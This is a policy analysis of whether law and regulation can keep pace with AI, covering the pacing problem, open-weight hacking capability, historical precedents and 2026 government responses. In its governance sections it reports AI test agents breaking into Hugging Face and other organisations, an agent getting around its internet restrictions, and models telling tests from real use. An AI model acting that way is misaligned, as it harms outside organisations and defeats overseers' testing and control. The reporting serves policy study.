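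Irreversible harm matters most for policy. A government that acts late can still do a lot of good if the harm shrinks once a rule is in place, but a late rule does little about harm that nobody can undo. Growth rates matter least, though they get the most attention because they are the easiest to measure.

### The pacing problem

The worry that law lags behind technology is much older than current AI. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, warned that technological change was outpacing the legal system. The law professor Gary Marchant described this lag, known as the pacing problem, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that some problems fall under obsolete rules, while others have no meaningful oversight.

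Rules become obsolete partly because legislators write them as if scientific knowledge won't change. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The rule became outdated and too strict as scientists found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most foods contain traces of such chemicals. Courts would not let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not relax the rule until 1996, when it exempted pesticide residues.

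Lawmaking has also become slower in some ways. Legislatures can deal with only a few issues each session and often wait for a crisis, while American regulators must now produce much more analysis to defend a new rule. Court cases can take years too. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled on things Microsoft had done six years earlier, and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

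Slow lawmaking has advantages, because people can plan around stable rules, and a rule written too early may lock in a poor technology. The fact that a technology is developing faster than the law is also weak evidence that it is dangerous. In the 2000s, many experts warned that regulation lagged far behind nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, and no disaster has followed.

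### Why acting early and acting late can both fail

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can easily change a technology early in its life but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem but not this dilemma, because legislators still wouldn't know early on what to prohibit. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, nevertheless calls the dilemma in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem.

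*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Collingridge thought such prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply.

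Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks that with most technologies, people know something about the effects before it is too late, though not everything. For example, people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of cars. When little is known about a technology's effects, he recommends developing several versions of it, including some that are easy to correct.

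Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on advisers from more than 30 countries. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Evidence about AI is unusually hard to gather. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Test results also do not reliably predict real-world risk, and developers have commercial reasons to keep information private.

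Amodei describes the dilemma from inside an AI company. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main danger, so the company supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. By 2026 he considered the risks clear enough for binding regulation and feared that policymakers' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI. Such regulation would apply to Anthropic and its competitors, so he has a commercial interest in its design.

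Kevin Frazier, a law and AI specialist, worries more about acting early. His *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) describes proposals in Utah and Washington to make AI companion apps remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to software. He says nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users might learn to ignore notices that matter. A useless reminder rule does little damage if legislators repeal it promptly, but the food additive rule lasted 38 years. Acting early is therefore safest when the rule is easy to repeal.

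### Why a 512-fold increase says little about danger

Suppose an AI capability measure doubles every four months, roughly the recent rate for METR's time horizon, and a law takes three years to pass. The measure would double nine times in those three years, growing by a factor of 512. If AI could complete half of one-hour tasks when work on the law began, it could complete half of 512-hour tasks by the time the law passed, each of which would take a person about three months of full-time work.

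The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The measure would grow about 47-fold in three years if it doubled every six and a half months, the average since 2019, and about 5,000-fold if it doubled every 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024.

The comparison also depends on how AI progress is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so it would gain about 42 points while the law was in progress, roughly twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The same models over the same three years could therefore show a 42-point gain on this index and a 512-fold increase on the other measure. Laws have no doubling time, so there is no common unit for claiming that AI moves 512 times faster than they do.

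Danger does not rise in proportion to either measure. An AI system that can complete 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a company's network cannot yet take it over, but a small improvement could change that. In other areas, AI may improve enormously without gaining any new way to do serious harm, just as graphics cards became far more powerful without needing new consumer law.

Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A law against breaking into computers applies whether the intruder uses a handwritten program or an AI agent. A law that covers only models trained above a certain amount of computing power can become obsolete much sooner, because developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power. The 512-fold figure is a good reason not to write today's technical limits into a statute, but it is not an estimate of the harm that would occur in the meantime.

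### How much time open models leave

Response time, the time from the first sign of a capability or harm to a working safeguard, is a useful measure of whether governance is keeping up because it can be compared with a deadline. In AI, part of that deadline is set by the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. After such a release, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as it could with a closed model, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

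*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

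One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it was compared with. The simulation was easier than a well-defended real network because nobody was trying to stop the attack. Open models had not yet been shown to match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

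The gap has not closed since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3. For AI capabilities overall, Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026.

A law that takes three years to pass takes five to nine times as long as the four to seven months that defenders may have. Companies can often respond within that time by changing a closed model's safeguards or repairing vulnerable software. But even a short delay can be too long. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

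On this measure, legislation begun only after a dangerous capability appears will usually be late. It can still be worthwhile if it can stop further harm. For example, new attacks continue after a capability spreads, and better defences can reduce them.

### Four older technologies

The table shows how long governance took to respond to four earlier technologies. Choosing the starting dates involves some judgement, especially for cars, which people knew to be dangerous from the beginning.

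| Technology | Starting point | Main safeguard | Delay | Effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974, biologists' public warning | 1976, US research guidelines | 2 years | in place before wide use |
| Cars | 1908, Ford's Model T | 1966, US federal safety law | 58 years | helped to prevent many later deaths |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, first paper on the damage | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years | stopped most new damage, with recovery taking decades |
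| Nuclear weapons | 1945, first test | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years | limited further spread |

All four technologies changed faster than the laws governing them, so comparing growth rates cannot explain why some cases went better than others. The length of the delay does not explain it either, since cars had the longest delay and a late law could still make them safer.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how well societies have managed such risks, instead considers how much people knew about each harm and how much control they had over its source. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, began with little knowledge and strong control. Nobody could rule out that an altered microbe would escape and spread, but most of the work took place in a few laboratories that depended on public money. In 1974 leading biologists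 asked their colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976, six years before the first medicine from the technique reached patients, and began to relax them in 1978. The guidelines were close to the easily corrected decision that Collingridge recommended. The article cautions that people may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky, rather than managed the risk well.

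Car safety had the opposite problem. People knew that crashes killed, but the federal government did not pass a law to regulate car design until 1966, when millions of cars were on the road and more than a million Americans had died in crashes. Because the deaths came one crash at a time, a late law could still help prevent later ones. Deaths per mile driven, which had already been falling, have since dropped by more than three-quarters.

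Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Thirteen years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. CFCs remain in the air for decades, so scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts late regulation as a success only if the environment avoids sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime, as the ozone layer did.

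Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of irreversible change. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Five countries had tested one by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them today. The treaty could not restore a world without the weapons, but it has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries low, partly because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that inspectors can track. An AI model is a file that anyone can copy, and the lead closed models have over open ones is many times shorter than the four years the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

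An advanced model that only a few companies can run is in some ways like early recombinant DNA, because a small group controls it and can still stop work on it. Releasing its weights removes that control permanently. How serious this is depends on what people can do with the model. If it mainly makes fraud cheaper, the harm will come in many small pieces, as with cars, and later rules can reduce it. If it substantially helps someone start a pandemic, a later rule would do little for the people already infected. Governments therefore need to consider whether harm is reversible for each capability rather than for AI as a whole. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because a single name covers many different activities.

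### A century compressed into ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries and inventions from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925, to show what could happen if technology sped up and institutions did not. People would walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War would last about seven months, and its first atomic bomb would fall three months after the project to build it began.

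If the events of the century after 1925 had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, would have taken place in late 1928 and lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide in 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

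The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thought, negotiation and election schedules keep roughly their old speed. If people and institutions sped up by the same factor, history would run faster with the same outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent case in which technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If a century of technology were compressed into a decade, a four-year presidential term would cover forty years' worth of it. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty still took 23 years to follow the bomb, it would arrive about 15 years after that decade had ended.

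The thought experiment illustrates what a tenfold acceleration would mean but is not evidence that one will happen. Its most frightening example, the atomic bomb, required huge factories to produce its fuel, and AI has so far sped up construction much less than software. The most immediate problems are therefore likely to involve software, such as AI that finds security flaws faster than organisations can repair them. The authors expect AI advisers to help leaders decide faster, but think the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions.

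### Whether governance has to keep up

Some critics object that governance doesn't need to match AI's pace, because much of it already applies to any technology. Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI. A company that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to be careful even before lawmakers pass a law specific to AI. Societies can also make themselves more resilient to shocks. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions' ability to respond to new threats. Frazier wants lawmakers to leave most ordinary AI uses alone and step in only for proven risks from the most advanced systems.

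This objection is strong for harms that are limited and repairable. If a faulty AI tool loses a customer's money, a court can order the company to pay it back, and that principle holds however many times the technology changes. The objection is much weaker for very large harms. Courts can only make a company pay what it has, and they may never identify a criminal who ran an open model on a private computer. Liability law had a similar weakness with nuclear power. In 1957 Congress limited the liability of nuclear plant operators because private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident.

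Requiring proof is also a problem when the harm is irreversible, because the most convincing proof would be the harm itself. Regulators would need to accept weaker evidence, such as near misses and the results of imperfect safety tests.

Resilience would help in either case, but how fast it can improve is disputed. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang, which locks up an organisation's data and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week,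 while a hospital cannot. Delangue's example shows that an AI company with skilled engineers can use an open model in its defence, but a hospital with old equipment and few security staff may need far longer to improve its defences than the few months by which closed models lead open ones.

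## How fast rules for AI have been made

Governments have taken from a few hours to more than six years to respond to developments in AI. Officials responded fastest when they could call a meeting or use a power they already had. Laws that give companies detailed duties took the longest.

### From proposal to enforcement

The table lists six sets of rules, from slowest to fastest. The figure in brackets is METR's 50 percent time horizon for the best public model at that date, rounded. METR tested the oldest models years after their release. The figure "16 hours or more" is a lower limit.

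| Rules | Proposed | Adopted | Enforceable | Time from proposal to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 (10 seconds) | May 2024 (under 10 minutes) | December 2027 and August 2028 | over 6½ and 7 years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2023 (3½ minutes) | May 2024 (under 10 minutes) | August 2026 (16 hours or more) | about 3 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 (1 hour) | December 2025 (5 to 6 hours) | January 2027 | nearly 2 years |
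| California's SB 53 | January 2025 (40 minutes) | September 2025 (3½ hours) | January 2026 (5 to 6 hours) | 1 year |
| EU amendments to the AI Act | November 2025 (4 hours) | by July 2026 (16 hours or more) | July 2026 (16 hours or more) | 8 months |
| China's rules on human-like AI | December 2025 (5 to 6 hours) | by July 2026 (16 hours or more) | July 2026 (16 hours or more) | under 7 months |

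The European Commission drafted the AI Act around what people use AI for. A system that screens job applicants or scores borrowers counts as high-risk, so its maker must test and document it and make sure a person can oversee it. The 2021 draft had no duties for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The European Parliament added such duties in June 2023. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

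The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025, while the technical standards for them were unfinished, the Commission proposed a delay. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, as the National Law Review reported that month. Duties for uses such as hiring now begin in December 2027, and duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices begin in August 2028. The amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The delay makes European governance look slow, but the amendments were the EU's fastest lawmaking on AI, and they show that legislators can correct a rule within months when they agree it isn't ready.

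California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It took a year to become law, or almost two counting from February 2024, when legislators introduced SB 1047, a much stricter bill that the governor vetoed that September.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. All three are disclosure laws that leave developers free to release what they like, and Amodei's company supported them. Other bills have moved more slowly. California's SB 813, proposed in February 2025 to let private bodies certify AI models, had not passed by the end of that year.

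China's rules cover AI that imitates a person, such as a companion app. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off some of their human-like agents before the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. The rules were made quickly partly because a regulator wrote them and no legislature had to vote on them. Writing rules for one kind of product is also easier than writing a law for AI as a whole.

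The US Congress has passed no comparable law on advanced models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to counter state AI laws (WilmerHale, 2026, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*), although the federal government had no such rules of its own. In July 2024, the British government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but its September 2026 AI update still listed no bill.

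### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that in tests had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, one of them 27 years old. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, supervised access so that they could repair their software first, and did not release the model to the public. The company had already briefed senior officials, which helps explain how the government could act on the day of the announcement.

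| Date in 2026 | Days after announcement | Response | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve brief the heads of five banks | no |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada meets banks and financial firms | no |
| 22 April | 15 | Bank of England's group meets | no |
| 1 June | 55 | European Commission confirms a deal with Anthropic on access to Mythos | only as far as Anthropic agreed |
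| 2 June | 56 | Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI | no |
| 12 June | 66 | US restricts access to two newer Anthropic models | yes, until 30 June |
| 1 August | 116 | White House completes a framework for testing models | no |

The first meeting was quick but informal. According to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, it produced no rules, written record or public statement. The country's two most senior financial regulators warned the bank chiefs but gave no indication of what the warning obliged them to do. If hackers later broke into one of those banks, a court might have to decide whether its directors had ignored a warning that nobody wrote down. The article compares the meeting with the pipeline security directives that regulators issued in a hurry after the 2021 Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack and had to keep revising over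 the next two years.

Other financial authorities reacted within weeks. Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, which most policymakers had expected to focus on the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* reported the Canadian meeting. In London, the matter went to a standing group that includes regulators, the national cyber security agency and the chief executives of the eight largest British banks, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. The group met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026), but this is weak evidence of readiness because the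 banks were partly judging themselves.

In Washington, the executive order took eight weeks, and disputes both delayed and weakened it. A draft from May gave the government 90 days to examine new models before release, but AI companies wanted a shorter period, according to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due, when some of the invited executives were already travelling. He said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China, CBS News reports in *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Some officials wanted mandatory testing, but David Sacks, an influential Trump ally who by then worked outside the White House, secured a voluntary system and a 30-day window, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

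The final order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds federal agencies but no AI companies. Agencies had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and 60 days to design a test of models' hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars using the section on this early access to create a mandatory licence. It also tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

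PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that the system closely resembles a mandatory Biden administration system that Trump revoked in January 2025. The United States had a rule of this kind well before Mythos and dropped it, so slow lawmaking cannot explain that part of the lag.

The agencies finished the testing framework by the August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy may make sense for a classified hacking test, since the details could help attackers, but it also prevents anyone outside the government and the companies from judging whether the safeguard works.

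The only binding step came three days after Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. It describes the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written justification.

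The order lasted 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A government can therefore stop a model's release almost immediately if it uses powers it already has. In this case the government had not published a standard, so other companies could not tell what would lead to the same order against them.

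### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that an agent built on its models was responsible. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system.

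The bill came quickly, but its text might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Legislators could fix this in a sentence or two, but the bill was still in committee in late November.

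Outside investigators took about five weeks to report on how the attack had happened, with OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publishing reports on 26 August. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, but no federal law requires a company to admit investigators after such an incident. In the second week of September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. At the end of the month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of several AI companies, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI's disclosure, so it does not count as a response.

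By early December, more than four months after the disclosure, the federal government had adopted no new binding rule for AI companies. Older laws also fit the case badly. The federal hacking statute mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI intended this one. California's SB 53 was in force, but most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in during a test that hurt nobody probably did not qualify.

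### What the voluntary measures require

The companies reacted faster than legislators. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and some higher-risk training for several weeks after finding that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions in a training run. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models and cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

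These pauses had real costs for the companies, but each company chose when its pause began, what it covered and when it ended, and outsiders could not verify much of that. OpenAI promised to resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By mid-November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, but drops an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. According to Semafor and the AI policy publication Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change came six weeks before Mythos, around the time the pledge might have begun to matter.

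SB 53 makes a policy like this partly binding on the companies it covers, because they must follow the framework they publish. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for violating its framework, but not for replacing it with a weaker one.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties.

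The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by then too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they keep to this schedule, the first auditors will start work about five and a half months after the Hugging Face break-in. The EU and California would take about that long to get a bill halfway through the legislative process. The end of December is the first real test of the accord, because outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor.

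### October to December 2026

The deadlines came from a task force on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The task force cannot make law. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it on 4 October and said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

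Trump's order in September required federal agencies to start using the new name, "super intelligence", immediately. He later said the Securities and Exchange Commission would make companies use it too. But a binding rule for companies would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and might then face a court challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Even a rule this narrow could take longer to make than the time between two generations of models.

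Rules on computer chips came faster because the Commerce Department already had authority over exports. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer already facing allegations that it helped to supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. The department's agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The blacklisting therefore came less than four weeks after the Times report,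 but a year or more after the department first suspected the company.

Congress has so far produced bills and new bodies. In November, members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus in the House, which plans to assess AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. By early December there were three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most duties in the strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would start 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Trump remains opposed to anything that might hinder the industry, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell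 & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

Federal control may already be tighter than the law suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing. If so, companies already face something like the licence that the June order ruled out, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute could provide.

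After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, a mistake that is more plausible since the events of July. The channel does not commit either country to limit what its companies build.

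### Whether AI outpaced these rules

AI capabilities clearly grew faster than the rules changed. METR's time horizon rose about eightfold in the year California took to pass SB 53, the quickest of the American laws. But SB 53 did not become obsolete, because a duty to publish a safety framework works the same way for a model with a 40-minute horizon as for one with a six-hour horizon. The EU's 2021 draft became partly obsolete because it left out the kind of model that soon mattered most, and legislators took about two years to add it.

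The record is mixed on whether safeguards arrived before a dangerous capability spread. Because open models lagged in hacking, defenders had until roughly October or November 2026 to prepare for attackers with something like Mythos. About 50 organisations could use Mythos to find their own security flaws from April, and about 200 from June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Banks were warned at the start. The June order also told agencies to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are least able to protect themselves. It is unclear how many received them.

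Defenders had those months mainly because Anthropic chose not to release the model. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said in April that the company had agreed to hold it back until officials had "figured everything out". If Anthropic had refused, no American law would have required it to wait, though the June directive suggests that the government would have found a way to force it to. This arrangement is fragile because several companies, some outside the United States, are likely to reach the same capability within months of one another.

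Neither the Mythos announcement nor the Hugging Face break-in is known to have caused irreversible harm, so the events of 2026 cannot show whether institutions would have prevented it. They do show which tools are quick enough to try. The testing framework took almost four months, but an order like the one of 12 June could cut off access within a day, as long as the model still ran only on its developer's computers.

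## Whether regulators could handle a surge of new technologies

Laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply to AI models and the companies that build them. Other rules, most of them decades older, cover inventions that AI might help people make, such as medicines and nuclear reactors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that the rules for AI are too weak, because AI creates unfamiliar dangers quickly, whereas the rules for inventions may be too slow, because governments wrote them for a time when fewer new products arrived.

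His main example is medicine. He expects AI to send regulators many more candidate drugs, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. Regulators test every candidate heavily because most fail, and he thinks the extra candidates would "jam or overload" the system. He wants agencies to decide now what proof they would need before letting a simulation replace an animal study, help choose a dose or stand in for part of a trial's comparison group, so that companies could use each method as soon as it worked. Faster drug approval would also help some of his company's customers.

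Whether people need permission to use a technology probably matters more than whether AI helped invent it. A company can't sell a new drug without approval, so a slow regulator delays the benefits. If a technology doesn't need approval, a slow regulator may not act until the harm has begun.

### The case for caution with drugs

Only about one in twelve drugs that enter trials reaches the market, so a regulator who doubts a new candidate is usually right. The FDA began asking for two successful final trials in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. According to The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that one trial would be enough by default.

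A surge would make that change riskier. At the usual statistical threshold, a worthless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. If 100 worthless drugs reach final trials each year, a one-trial rule lets through two or three a year, and a two-trial rule about one every 16 years. With 1,000 worthless drugs, the one-trial rule would let through 25 a year. However, a two-trial rule also rejects more drugs that work, since an effective drug with a 90 percent chance of passing each trial has only an 81 percent chance of passing both.

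Amodei answers that AI will produce better drugs as well as more of them. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But AI-derived drugs have so far succeeded in phase 2 trials at fairly ordinary rates, and a smaller trial may still have to follow each patient for a year.

He also wants more use of surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the benefit patients want. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on this kind of evidence. A larger trial later found no benefit, and the agency withdrew its approval in 2023.

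Amodei himself warns against "snake-oil drugs". His proposal to agree on standards for simulations in advance is sound because it would not lower the standard of proof. His broader request that regulators be less sceptical of surprising results depends on a jump in drug quality that has not happened yet.

### When applications outrun reviewers

An agency that receives more applications than it can review builds up a backlog:

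backlog after t years = starting backlog + (applications per year − reviews per year) × t

As long as applications arrive faster than they are reviewed, the backlog grows without limit. The US Patent and Trademark Office publishes the figures needed to calculate this growth for patents. A patent lets an inventor stop others from copying an invention, but nobody needs one to sell a product, so a patent backlog does less damage than one at the FDA would.

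The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received 475,233 new applications in the year to September 2025 and ended it with 788,229 that no examiner had reviewed, according to its director, Squires (2026), in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*. In April 2026, USPTO (2026) announced that first reviews were exceeding new applications for the first time in nearly a decade, so the office can review about as many applications as it receives. At that rate and with that backlog, a new application would wait about 20 months for its first review, close to the 22 months that Squires reported for February 2026.

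Now suppose AI doubles the number of applications and the office reviews as many as before.

| Years after applications double | Unreviewed applications | Wait for a first review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 million | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 1.3 million | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 5.5 million | 11.7 years |

The wait would grow by a year every year. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the filing date, so an inventor who applied in the tenth year would wait more than half of that time, although the law extends some patents to make up for the office's delays. If the office raised its capacity by 10 percent every year, the backlog would still grow for seven years and peak at about 2.5 million applications.

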